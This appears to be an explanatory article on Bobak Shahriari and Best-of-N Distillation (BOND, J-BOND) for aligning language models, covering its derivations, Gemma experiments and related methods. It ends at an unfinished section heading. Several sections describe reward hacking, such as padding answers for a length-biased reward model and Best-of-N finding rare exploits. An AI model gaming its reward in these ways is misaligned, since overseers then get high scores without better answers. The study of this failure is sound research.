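# Bobak Shahriari and Best-of-N Distillation for Aligning Language Models

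## Shahriari's career and the basics of Best-of-N sampling

Bobak Shahriari is a reinforcement learning researcher at Google DeepMind. With nineteen others, he co-wrote *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. It introduces Best-of-N Distillation, a method for aligning language models, which means training them to give the kind of answers people want. Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to improve a model's answers by having it produce several and keeping the best. This works well but multiplies the computation needed, so BOND trains a model to reach the same quality in one attempt.

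Shahriari earned a doctorate at the University of British Columbia in 2016. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Bobak Shahriari* entry lists Alexandre Bouchard-Côté and Nando de Freitas as advisors. The thesis, *Practical Bayesian optimization with application to tuning machine learning algorithms* (2016), is about searching efficiently for the best input to a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate.

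dblp's *Bobak Shahriari* page, part of a computer science bibliography, shows where the work went from there. Most entries from 2013 to 2017 concern Bayesian optimization. In 2019 the subject changes to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The first entry of that kind is a DeepMind paper on learning from demonstrations, and the 2020 software framework Acme follows. Papers on language model alignment start in 2024. Besides BOND there are two: one on learning from positive feedback, negative feedback or both, with Shahriari as third of twelve authors, and one on reward models that adapt to individual people, which ML Anthology's *Shahriari, Bobak* page places at the NeurIPS conference of 2025, with Shahriari sixth of nine.

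Over the same period, Shahriari worked on Gemma, Google DeepMind's family of openly released language models. *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024) lists Shahriari as a contributor to the first version. Shahriari was a core contributor to the second version, described in *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), and is also listed as a contributor in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and, with more than two hundred others, in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026). None of these reports gives Shahriari's job title.

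The available sources do not show what Shahriari personally contributed to BOND. Shahriari is seventh in the author list, Pier Giuseppe Sessa is the corresponding author, and the main text does not say who did what. The preprint, *BOND* by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), misspells Shahriari's name as "Shariari", so searches by author may miss it. News and web searches found no statement by Shahriari on AI risk or AI governance. The BOND paper closes with the hope that the work will help make AI systems safer and more reliable, but that statement, like the paper's technical claims, comes from all twenty authors.

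### Policies, reward models and reward hacking

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. Aligning the model means moving probability from worse answers to better ones.

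Sessa and colleagues write that developers usually train a large model in three stages. They first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), and finally apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model from the second stage normally serves as the reference policy, the starting point from which RLHF should not move the model too far.

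RLHF trains a model to produce answers that score higher, but people cannot grade every answer the model produces in training. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these preferences to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The reward model can be much larger than the model being trained, called the policy, and *Gemma 2* used one that was an order of magnitude larger.

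The standard RLHF objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score r(y) of the answers y that the policy produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over answers drawn from the new policy, and it is zero if the two policies are identical. The order of the two distributions matters because the average is over answers from the first. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At a divergence of one nat, the new policy gives its own answers, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times the probability that the reference policy gave them. The number β sets how much the penalty grows with each nat.

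This problem has an exact solution, at least on paper. The best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

so every answer keeps its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Take two answers that were equally likely at the start, one scoring a single point higher than the other. At β = 1 the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely; at β = 0.1 it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Since reward scores have no natural unit, a value of β that suits one reward model may be far too loose or too tight for another, and developers have to find it by trial.

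One reason to keep a policy close to its starting point is that fine-tuning can erase knowledge and skills learned in the first stage of training but not measured by the reward model. A policy that stays close keeps more of them.

The other reason is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model without giving better answers. A reward model only approximates human judgement and is fitted to a finite number of comparisons. If the people who made those comparisons tended to prefer longer answers because they were more often complete, the reward model may score length itself highly, and a policy under strong optimization will learn to pad. The problem is older than language models. Sessa and colleagues cite *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, a 2016 article by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a program that learned to play a boat-racing game.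 The program collected points by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

The KL penalty helps because a reward model's scores are most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, which tend to resemble what the reference policy already produces. However, the penalty applies at the same rate to real improvements and to tricks that exploit the reward model, and a policy can pick up a bad habit such as padding with only a modest increase in KL.

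### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses the same reward model but doesn't change the policy's weights. For each prompt, the system draws N answers from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Sessa and colleagues trace the technique to a 2020 paper by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues. It has no β to tune and avoids the risk of a failed training run. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or compressing the reward scale doesn't affect which answer is returned.

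The drawback of Best-of-N is that its computation grows in proportion to N. Best-of-16 requires sixteen full generations for every answer a user sees, plus sixteen passes through a reward model that may be larger than the policy. Running the generations in parallel saves time but not computation. RLHF also takes a lot of computation, but a developer does it once, whereas Best-of-N repeats the extra work for every query as long as the model is in service.

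The benefit of drawing more samples is easiest to calculate when no two answers tie and the model almost never produces the same answer twice. If we draw N answers for Best-of-N and one more for comparison, all N + 1 come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to be the best. The extra answer is the best with probability 1/(N + 1), so Best-of-N beats a single sample with probability N/(N + 1), which is two-thirds for N = 2 and four-fifths for N = 4.

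The distance from the reference policy takes one more step. Let u be the reward quantile of an answer, the probability that a random answer from the reference policy scores no higher. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N answers has a quantile below u only if all N of them do, and the chance of that is u^N. The derivative of this expression gives the factor by which Best-of-N multiplies the probability of each answer:

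N · u^(N−1)

With N = 4, the very best answers become four times as likely, an answer of median quality becomes half as likely, and one at the tenth percentile falls to 0.4 percent of its former probability. No answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of N, so the procedure reduces the probability of bad answers by much larger factors than it increases the probability of good ones.

The KL divergence of Best-of-N from the reference policy is the average logarithm of that factor, taken over the answers that Best-of-N returns. The logarithm is log N + (N − 1) · log u, and the average of log u over those answers is −1/N. The result is

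KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Sessa and colleagues credit these results to Jacob Hilton's 2023 note *KL divergence of max-of-n* and to a 2024 paper by Ahmad Beirami and colleagues that refined it.

| N | KL from the reference policy (nats) | Win rate against a single sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from 16 samples to 64 quadruples the compute and adds about four percentage points to the win rate, while the KL grows by nearly 0.7 nats with each doubling of N.

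The KL formula is exact only if answers do not repeat. Otherwise, as Beirami and colleagues showed, it is an upper bound, and it can be loose for short answers. For example, suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Best-of-4 returns the wrong answer only if all four draws are wrong, which happens one time in sixteen. The true KL is then 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As N grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the policy always gives the right answer. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate of Best-of-4 is also lower here, at 72 percent instead of 80.

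The formula can overstate the KL but never understate it. If each draw is given a random number as a tie-breaker, no two draws are ever equal, so the formula holds exactly for the pairs of answer and number. Discarding the numbers can only make the two distributions harder to tell apart, so the KL for the answers alone cannot be higher. For answers several paragraphs long, exact repeats are usually so rare that the difference hardly matters.

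Best-of-N comes close to the highest win rate that any method can achieve at the same KL. In the case without repeats, the best possible policy at the same KL as Best-of-4 wins 80.4 percent of the time, against 80.0 percent for Best-of-4. Sessa and colleagues cite similar findings from experiments in which Best-of-N reached high reward at low KL, and from a theoretical analysis by Joy Qiping Yang and colleagues (2024). This makes the Best-of-N distribution an attractive target for training. The only serious objection to it is the extra computation needed to sample from it, which a model that had learned to imitate it would avoid.

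All these win rates are based on the reward model's own scores. They hold for any reward model, including one that gives padded answers higher scores, so a win rate of 94 percent does not show what human readers would choose. A larger N also makes it more likely that the selected answer is one the reward model overrates. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect, called reward model overoptimization, in 2023, and Sessa and colleagues cite their work when they warn that too large an N will eventually cause it. Best-of-N has no explicit KL penalty, so the choice of N has to serve the purpose that β serves in RLHF.

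## How BOND and J-BOND train a model to imitate Best-of-N

### The exact Best-of-N distribution

To imitate Best-of-N, a policy has to return each answer with the same probability as Best-of-N. The factor N · u^(N−1) from the previous section is exact only if answers never repeat. A language model chooses among finitely many token sequences and can produce the same one twice, so Sessa and colleagues start with a formula that allows for repeats. They assume that no two different answers have the same score, or that a fixed rule breaks ties.

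Let p≤(y) be the reward quantile of an answer y (u in the previous section), and let p<(y) be the probability that a random answer from the reference policy scores strictly lower. The two differ by π_ref(y), the chance that the random answer is y itself. According to Theorem 1 of the BOND paper, Best-of-N returns y with probability

π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · p≤(y)^(N−1) · S(y)

where S(y) = 1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1) and q = p<(y)/p≤(y).

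The proof has one case for each draw i at which a winning y could first appear. In case i, the i − 1 earlier draws all scored lower than y, draw i produced y, and the N − i later draws scored no higher. The probability of this is p<(y)^(i−1) · π_ref(y) · p≤(y)^(N−i), and summing over i from 1 to N gives the theorem. The sum simplifies to p≤(y)^N − p<(y)^N, the probability that all N draws score no higher than y minus the probability that they all score lower.

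The factor p≤(y)^(N−1) reduces the probability of every answer except the best, and does so far more for bad answers than for good ones. S(y) corrects for drawing the same answer more than once. It equals 1 for the worst answer, which Best-of-N returns only if all N draws produce it. For answers so rare that they are almost never drawn twice, S(y) is close to N, and the theorem simplifies to N · u^(N−1).

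Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, ranked 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and the reference policy gives each a quarter of the time. Under Best-of-2, the top answer has p≤ = 1 and p< = 3/4, so its probability is 1/4 · 1 · (1 + 3/4) = 7/16. The worst answer has p≤ = 1/4 and p< = 0, so its probability is 1/4 · 1/4 · 1 = 1/16.

| Rank of the answer | Reference policy | Best-of-2 | Best-of-2 applied twice |
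|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 15/256 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 65/256 |
| 4 (best) | 1/4 | 7/16 | 175/256 |

The last column applies Best-of-2 to the distribution in the previous column. The top answer is now passed over only if neither draw produces it, which has probability (9/16)² = 81/256. Best-of-4 on the reference policy gives the same result, because the probability that none of four draws produces the top answer is (3/4)⁴ = 81/256. Choosing the better of two winners, each the better of two answers, is the same as choosing the best of four.

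### The reward that Best-of-N maximizes

The best policy for the RLHF objective is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The Best-of-N distribution has this form too, if the reward and the penalty strength are

r_BOND(y) = log p≤(y) + log S(y)/(N−1)

β = 1/(N−1)

Dividing this reward by β and taking the exponential gives back p≤(y)^(N−1) · S(y). The Best-of-N distribution is therefore the exact solution to an RLHF problem. N sets the strength of the KL penalty, with β equal to 1 for N = 2 and 1/15 for N = 16.

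The second term of the reward is a small correction for repeats, between 0 and (log N)/(N−1), which is 0.18 for N = 16. When repeats are rare, it is nearly the same for almost every answer, and adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the best policy. Sessa and colleagues found that it made no significant difference and left it out of training, so the reward is in effect the logarithm of the quantile.

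A quantile, like Best-of-N, depends only on how answers rank against each other. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *InfAlign* that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the quantile unchanged. Using it as the reward avoids having to match β to an arbitrary reward scale, but it also discards information, since an answer that narrowly beats all the others gets the same reward as one that beats them by a wide margin.

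The logarithm makes differences among bad answers count most, so a policy gains most by avoiding its worst answers. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to the reward, while moving from the 90th to the top adds only 0.11.

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two properties, the dependence on rank alone and the emphasis on bad answers, make the BOND reward more robust to reward hacking than standard RLHF. They do not test this directly. In a related experiment, Balashankar and colleagues added a stock phrase, such as "Sure", to the start of the preferred answers in reward models' training data, then tested the models on pairs in which the worse answer had the phrase. Models whose scores they had converted to quantiles stayed more accurate than the others. However, the experiment did not include a policy trained with BOND, and the source of the gain is unclear, because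 they also prove that the conversion cannot reverse the order of two answers to the same prompt.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the conjecture by showing that the true quality of Best-of-N answers can fall as N grows, even though Best-of-N uses only ranks. The outcome depends on the average true quality of answers at each reward quantile. If quality drops near the top because the reward model overrates some of the highest-scoring answers, a large enough N will concentrate on those answers. With N = 64, nearly half of the answers Best-of-N returns come from the top 1 percent. In one test, a reward model that saw answers to mathematics problems without the questions gave its best results at N = 4, and by N = 256 the share of correct answers had fallen by six percentage points. None of the reward models showed a clear fall when they also saw the questions.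 In public collections of answers to tasks with checkable solutions, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation.

The logarithm does little to prevent this kind of failure. It gives only a small extra reward to answers at the very top, but a large N also means a small β, which magnifies every difference in reward. With N = 64, Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a top answer by a factor about 760 times larger than the factor for an answer at the 90th percentile. As a remedy, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes sampling from the reference policy's top 1/M of answers without favoring the highest scores among them.

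### Forward KL, backward KL and the Jeffreys divergence

BOND trains the policy π to minimize a divergence from the Best-of-N distribution. If the policy could match that distribution perfectly, any sensible divergence would lead to the same result. A model trained for a limited time matches it only approximately, so the choice of divergence determines which errors the model makes.

The forward KL, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), is an average over answers that Best-of-N returns. To reduce it, the developer draws N answers from the reference policy, keeps the best and trains the policy to make that answer more likely. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The forward KL becomes very large if the policy almost never gives an answer that Best-of-N returns regularly. Training therefore pushes the policy to cover everything Best-of-N might return, which can spread its probability too widely and include poor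 answers.

The backward KL, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), is an average over the policy's own answers. It penalizes the policy for giving answers that Best-of-N would rarely return, but only mildly for leaving good answers out. In the example with four answers, a policy that always gives the top one has a backward KL of 0.83 nats from Best-of-2, but an infinite forward KL. Training on backward KL alone can therefore make a policy collapse onto a narrow set of answers.

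Reducing the backward KL turns out to be a form of reinforcement learning. Its gradient is the average, over answers y from the policy, of

∇log π(y) · (log π(y) − log π_BoN(y))

By Theorem 1, log π_BoN(y) equals log π_ref(y) + (N−1) · r_BOND(y). Substituting this and taking out a factor of −(N−1) gives

−(N−1) · E[∇log π(y) · (r_BOND(y) − β · (log π(y) − log π_ref(y)))]

with β = 1/(N−1). Apart from the constant in front, this is the gradient that REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, uses for the RLHF objective. The policy produces an answer, and training makes that answer more or less likely according to its reward minus the KL penalty. To reduce noise, Sessa and colleagues subtract a baseline, the average result for the other answers in the batch. Their final formula is correct, but the next-to-last line of the derivation in their appendix divides r_BOND by N − 1 where it should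 multiply.

The reward depends on each answer's quantile, which isn't known exactly. Sessa and colleagues estimate it by drawing several answers from the reference policy for the same prompt, 16 in their first experiments, and counting the share that score no higher. The reward is the logarithm of that share. The ICLR text omits the logarithm where it first describes this step, but includes it in the definition of the reward and in the section on J-BOND. An answer that scores below all 16 samples has an estimated quantile of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so any implementation needs a lower limit. Sessa and colleagues also tried training a second model to predict the quantile from the prompt and the answer.

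To balance the two kinds of error, BOND uses the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of both KLs:

(1 − w) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_BoN)

The paper calls the weight β, which is unrelated to the β of RLHF. In training, the weighted average becomes a sum of a fine-tuning loss on the best samples and a policy-gradient loss on the policy's own samples. Sessa and colleagues give the two equal weight in their main experiments.

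The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the backward KL preserves more of a model's earlier knowledge than the forward KL, even though the forward KL covers more answers. Fine-tuning on outside examples can lower the probability of what the model already knew, while reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already gives and can leave the rest unchanged. The backward part of the Jeffreys divergence can therefore help limit forgetting as well as raise the reward.

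### Iterative BOND

A developer who uses BOND as described so far still has to choose N. A small N limits how far the policy can improve. A large N risks overoptimization. According to Sessa and colleagues, it also increases the effect of errors in the quantile estimates and requires more sampling, because each training example for the forward KL needs N generations. For example, with N = 16, estimating a quantile as 0.95 when it is 0.90 more than doubles the target probability of that answer.

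Iterative BOND addresses the heavy computation and the estimation errors by repeating a small step. It keeps a second policy, the anchor, which starts as a copy of the reference policy. It trains the main policy to imitate Best-of-n sampling from the anchor, with a small n such as 2. After a set number of training steps, it replaces the anchor with a copy of the main policy and repeats the process. As the example with four answers showed, two rounds of Best-of-2 amount to Best-of-4. In general, M rounds of Best-of-n amount to Best-of-n^M, so ten rounds of Best-of-2 correspond to Best-of-1,024 without drawing 1,024 samples for any prompt. The equivalence is exact only if the policy imitates its target perfectly in every round.

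The developer no longer has to fix N in advance, but must decide when to stop. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each round replaces the policy with its own Best-of-n version, the process converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, according to the reward model. When every answer has a different score, that policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. In the example with four answers, the top answer's probability reaches 90 percent after three rounds of Best-of-2 and 99 percent after four. The paper also shows that mixing in some of the original reference policy at every round makes the process converge to a less extreme policy, which balances win rate against KL.

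Without such a pull, nothing limits how far the policy can eventually move. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a fixed number of samples caps the KL divergence from the reference policy, and that letting the number grow removes the cap. It also notes that Best-of-N can find a rare exploit only if one of the samples contains it. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw that earns the highest possible score. Best-of-16 would return such an answer for about one prompt in 600. Fourteen perfect rounds of Best-of-2, equivalent to Best-of-16,384, would do so for about four prompts in five.

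Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the term hacking threshold for the point after which true quality falls while the reward model's scores keep rising. Iterative BOND moves through increasing values of N in a single run, so a developer can save the policy at many stages and choose among the saved versions. Finding the threshold still requires a measure of quality other than the reward model.

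### One training step of J-BOND

J-BOND is the practical version of iterative BOND, with n = 2 and the Jeffreys divergence. Generating text is the slowest part of this kind of training, so the algorithm generates only three answers per prompt, one from the policy and two from the anchor. The reward model scores all three, and a training step then combines three terms.

1. For the forward KL, J-BOND takes the better of the two anchor answers and trains the policy to make it more likely.
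2. For the backward KL, it compares the policy's answer with both anchor answers. The reward is −log 16, about −2.77, if the policy's answer is worse than both, and 0 otherwise. J-BOND subtracts log π(y) − log π_anchor(y) from this reward, with no further weighting because β = 1 for n = 2, and uses the result in a policy-gradient update, optionally after subtracting a baseline.
3. An additional KL penalty, whose strength γ the developer chooses, keeps the policy closer to the anchor. The printed pseudocode has the wrong sign for this term and would push the policy away from the anchor, but the paper's equation for the overall objective is correct.

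After the step, J-BOND moves the anchor's weights a small way toward the policy's:

new anchor = (1 − η) · old anchor + η · policy

The anchor is an exponential moving average of past policies. With η = 0.02, the value in the main experiments, about half of the average comes from the last 34 steps. The anchor therefore moves smoothly, and Sessa and colleagues report that this makes training more stable than replacing the anchor at intervals. Because training no longer has separate rounds to count, a J-BOND run does not correspond to any exact value of N. Both KL penalties are measured against the moving anchor, and J-BOND uses the original reference policy only as a starting point, so it lacks the constant pull toward that policy that Yang and colleagues add.

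J-BOND uses a reward of −log 16 or 0 in place of the estimated log quantile, which would be nearly useless with only two anchor answers. The estimated quantile could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. J-BOND's reward penalizes only clear failures, in keeping with the logarithm's emphasis on bad answers. The paper reports no benefit from a separate reward for answers that fall between the two anchors.

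The number 16 comes from matching the average reward to the log quantile at one point. If an answer has quantile p among the anchor's answers, a random anchor answer scores higher with probability 1 − p, and two independent ones both score higher with probability (1 − p)². A negative reward α, given only when both score higher, therefore averages α · (1 − p)². Sessa and colleagues chose α so that this average equals log p for a median answer (p = 0.5). Then α/4 = −log 2, so α = −4 log 2 = −log 16.

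| Quantile of the policy's answer | Average J-BOND reward | Log quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.72 | −4.61 |
| 0.10 | −2.25 | −2.30 |
| 0.25 | −1.56 | −1.39 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| 0.90 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

The approximation is close from about the 10th percentile upward. Below that, J-BOND penalizes answers less than the exact BOND reward would, because its penalty can never exceed 2.77 while the log quantile falls without limit. Rewards in individual steps also vary a lot around their averages. At the start of training, when the policy and the anchor are identical, two-thirds of the policy's answers receive a reward of 0, whether they are mediocre or excellent.

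### The comparison with iterated amplification

Sessa and colleagues write that BOND "incorporates the principles of iterated amplification", an idea from AI safety research. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks too difficult for a person to perform or judge alone. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model and combines their answers. The model then learns to produce such combined answers by itself, and the person can use the improved model on harder questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the version based on imitation as repeatedly training a model to imitate its own amplified form.

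Iterative BOND uses the same loop. It amplifies the anchor policy with best-of-n sampling, which means generating several answers and picking the one with the highest reward. This improves on the anchor policy but takes more computation. The main policy learns to match the result in a single attempt, and the improved policy then updates the anchor.

Unlike BOND, iterated amplification has no external reward function. Its standard of quality comes from how the person breaks up questions and combines the results. Christiano and colleagues describe the lack of an external reward function as the key difference from Expert Iteration, an otherwise similar method in which a model learns to imitate the better moves that a search algorithm finds for a known objective, such as winning a board game. BOND is closer to Expert Iteration because it relies on a reward model. Its loop improves the policy's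 answers but leaves the reward model unchanged, so it does not address the problem that led to iterated amplification, which is how to supervise a model on tasks that people cannot judge.

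## What the experiments show, and how other alignment methods compare

### BOND on news summaries

Sessa and colleagues first tested BOND on XSum, a collection of news articles that a model has to summarize in one sentence each. The policy was a version of T5, an older Google language model, fine-tuned on example summaries. A second T5 model supplied the reward by judging whether the article supported the summary.

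Shahriari and his colleagues trained policies for N = 4, 8 and 16 on forward KL alone, on backward KL alone and on an equal mix of the two. Only the mix reduced both divergences. It also raised the policy's average log quantile about as much as backward KL did, and more than forward KL did. In a later test of five weightings of the two divergences on the language model Gemma 7B, the equal mix also did best. Both tests measured success using the same reward model used in training.

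The quantile estimates were fairly coarse, because Sessa and colleagues used only 32 samples for each one, even in evaluation. With N = 16, a difference of one sample changes the estimated Best-of-N probability of a top answer by a factor of 1.6. They also trained a model to predict quantiles, which needed only one reference sample per article and, with N = 8, worked about as well as drawing 16 samples.

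Another test compared iterative BOND with fixed values of N. A policy that imitates Best-of-N perfectly has an average log quantile of −1/N, so a run with N = 4 should stop improving near −0.25 and one with N = 16 near −0.06. The fixed runs did level off, sooner for smaller N. Iterative runs with n = 2 and n = 4, which replaced the anchor every 1,000 steps, kept improving. However, iterative and fixed runs reached about the same log quantile at the same KL from the reference policy.

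### J-BOND against REINFORCE on Gemma 7B

The main test of J-BOND used Gemma 7B, a model from early 2024, and a large reward model. The aim was to make Gemma a better conversational partner. The baseline was REINFORCE with two answers per prompt, run with the KL penalty strength β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

REINFORCE was sensitive to the choice of β, and a stronger penalty lowered both its reward and its KL. J-BOND's reward rose throughout the run while its KL grew steadily, and at any given KL it had a higher reward than all four REINFORCE runs. Sessa and colleagues present not having to choose β as a key advantage, but J-BOND has other settings that affect its results. In tests on the smaller Gemma 2B, a faster-moving anchor made the reward rise faster, and a stronger extra KL penalty slowed the policy's drift and improved the trade-off between reward and KL.

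The exact solution of the RLHF objective has the highest average reward of any policy at the same KL, because a policy with more reward at that KL would score higher on the objective. The REINFORCE runs must therefore have fallen short of their optimum, and J-BOND's lead comes from its training process rather than from a better target.

The moving-average anchor is a likely reason for J-BOND's advantage over REINFORCE. Sessa and colleagues compared it with an anchor that they replaced every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the KL from the reference policy grew much less with the moving average. REINFORCE had no such anchor, and the paper includes no run that adds one, so the comparison with REINFORCE doesn't separate the benefit of imitating Best-of-N from the benefit of averaging weights. The methods are also compared at equal KL, not equal computation, and J-BOND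 generates three answers per prompt while REINFORCE generates two.

To evaluate the policies without relying on the reward model, Sessa and colleagues ran four standard benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (competition mathematics problems), and Big-Bench Hard, or BBH (varied reasoning tasks). They also had Gemini, Google's larger model, compare each policy's answers with those of three models from the company Mistral, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better).

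| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH | 26.8 | 28 |
| BBH | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| Judged against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Judged against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Judged against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |

J-BOND is ahead in every row, and the paper says it wins "consistently and significantly", but gives no error bars or significance tests. A rough calculation from the benchmark sizes suggests that only the GSM8K result is clearly more than chance. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so its 8.8-point gap is about 4.5 standard errors. The gaps on the other three benchmarks are between 0.9 and 1.5 standard errors, assuming the GPQA score comes from the main set of 448 questions. This calculation treats the two scores as independent and leaves out variation between training runs, which could be larger.

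The differences in judged scores are very small. Scores move in half-point steps, so a gap of 0.02 could come from a one-step change on four prompts in a hundred. An automated judge may also share some of the reward model's biases, such as a bias toward longer answers, and the paper doesn't include answer lengths.

Sessa and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the best. They do not say how many they compared or whether they used the same tests to choose the best one. Because the table includes only the best versions, it cannot show whether quality fell later in training, which would be a sign of reward hacking. To test the conjecture that BOND resists reward hacking, they would have needed to track an independent measure of quality throughout training with both methods. Sessa and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the 2024 preprint that BOND outperforms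 other RLHF algorithms by improving benchmark results, but the ICLR abstract does not include that sentence.

The scores also come from an earlier generation of models. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the smallest Gemma 4 model scores 43.4 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, when it reasons before answering. It is unknown whether J-BOND's lead over REINFORCE would carry over to such models.

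### Other ways to distill Best-of-N

Variational Best-of-N (vBoN), which Afra Amini, Tim Vieira and Ryan Cotterell proposed in 2024, targets the same distribution as BOND, but it minimizes only the backward KL and needs a fixed N. It also estimates each quantile from several reference samples, which Sessa and colleagues consider impractical with millions of prompts. They therefore tested a modified vBoN that used J-BOND's two-sample reward, with N from 4 to 512, and found that J-BOND achieved higher reward at the same KL.

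This experiment tested a modified version of vBoN, and the change probably hurt its performance. In J-BOND, the anchor improves along with the policy, so answers keep scoring below both comparison samples and incurring the penalty. If the samples come from the original reference policy, as vBoN's target requires, the penalty becomes rare as the policy improves. A policy as good as Best-of-16 would incur it about once in 150 answers. Even with perfect training, the modified method at N = 64 would reach an average quantile of only 0.957, about the same as Best-of-22.

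BoNBoN, by Lin Gui, Cristina Gârbacea and Victor Veitch (2024), also learns from the worst of the N answers. It combines fine-tuning on the best answer with a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Sessa and colleagues describe BoNBoN but do not compare J-BOND with it experimentally.

*Faster WIND* introduces WIND, short for "win rate dominance", to reduce the computation that iterative BOND requires. WIND aims more directly at the policy that repeated Best-of-n distillation converges to. The BOND paper does not compare BOND with WIND either, so its experiments do not show which of the four methods works best.

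Distillation may also be the wrong choice for a developer who plans to keep using Best-of-N after training. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning Gemma 2B on the best of 16 samples improved its Best-of-N accuracy on MATH, but reinforcement learning aimed at Best-of-N accuracy improved it more. This may be because drawing many answers helps most when they differ, while distillation concentrates a policy on the answers it already ranks highly. BOND is designed to produce a good answer from a single attempt, so this result doesn't count against it.

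Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study reward models trained on data that pairs the best of N answers with a rejected one. They fit a Bradley–Terry model, the standard type of reward model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference between their scores. If the rejected answer is an independent draw from the reference policy, the ideal learned score is log π_BoN(y) − log π_ref(y), plus a constant for each prompt. By Theorem 1 of the BOND paper, this log ratio equals N − 1 times the BOND reward. So a developer could, in principle, learn the BOND reward from comparisons without estimating quantiles.

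When data is limited, a larger N makes each comparison clearer but leaves fewer comparisons among middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating answers is the limiting factor.

### BOND in the training of Gemma

Google DeepMind has used BOND to train at least one released model family. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement learning phase used "improved versions of BOND", WARM and WARP. The report doesn't explain the improvements. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of several policies.

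Gemma 3 was rated much higher than its predecessor in blind comparisons by human raters. Its 27-billion-parameter version had a preliminary rating of 1338, compared with 1220 for the corresponding Gemma 2 model, which implies that it would win about two-thirds of direct comparisons. It is unclear how much BOND contributed, because Gemma 3 also had a new architecture, different training data and a larger model to learn from, and the Gemma 3 report doesn't include a run without BOND.

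The rewards had changed too. Besides human preferences, Gemma 3 learned from whether code ran correctly and whether mathematical answers were right. The published J-BOND algorithm is poorly suited to such right-or-wrong rewards, because its backward term penalizes a wrong answer only if both anchor answers are right. On a problem that the anchor solves one time in ten, it penalizes only 1 percent of wrong answers. The forward term still helps, since at least one of the two anchor answers is right 19 percent of the time. The improved version may handle this differently.

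The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, plus a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. The report does not name or cite BOND, so it is unclear whether Gemma 4 used the method.

### PMPO: learning from accepted and rejected answers

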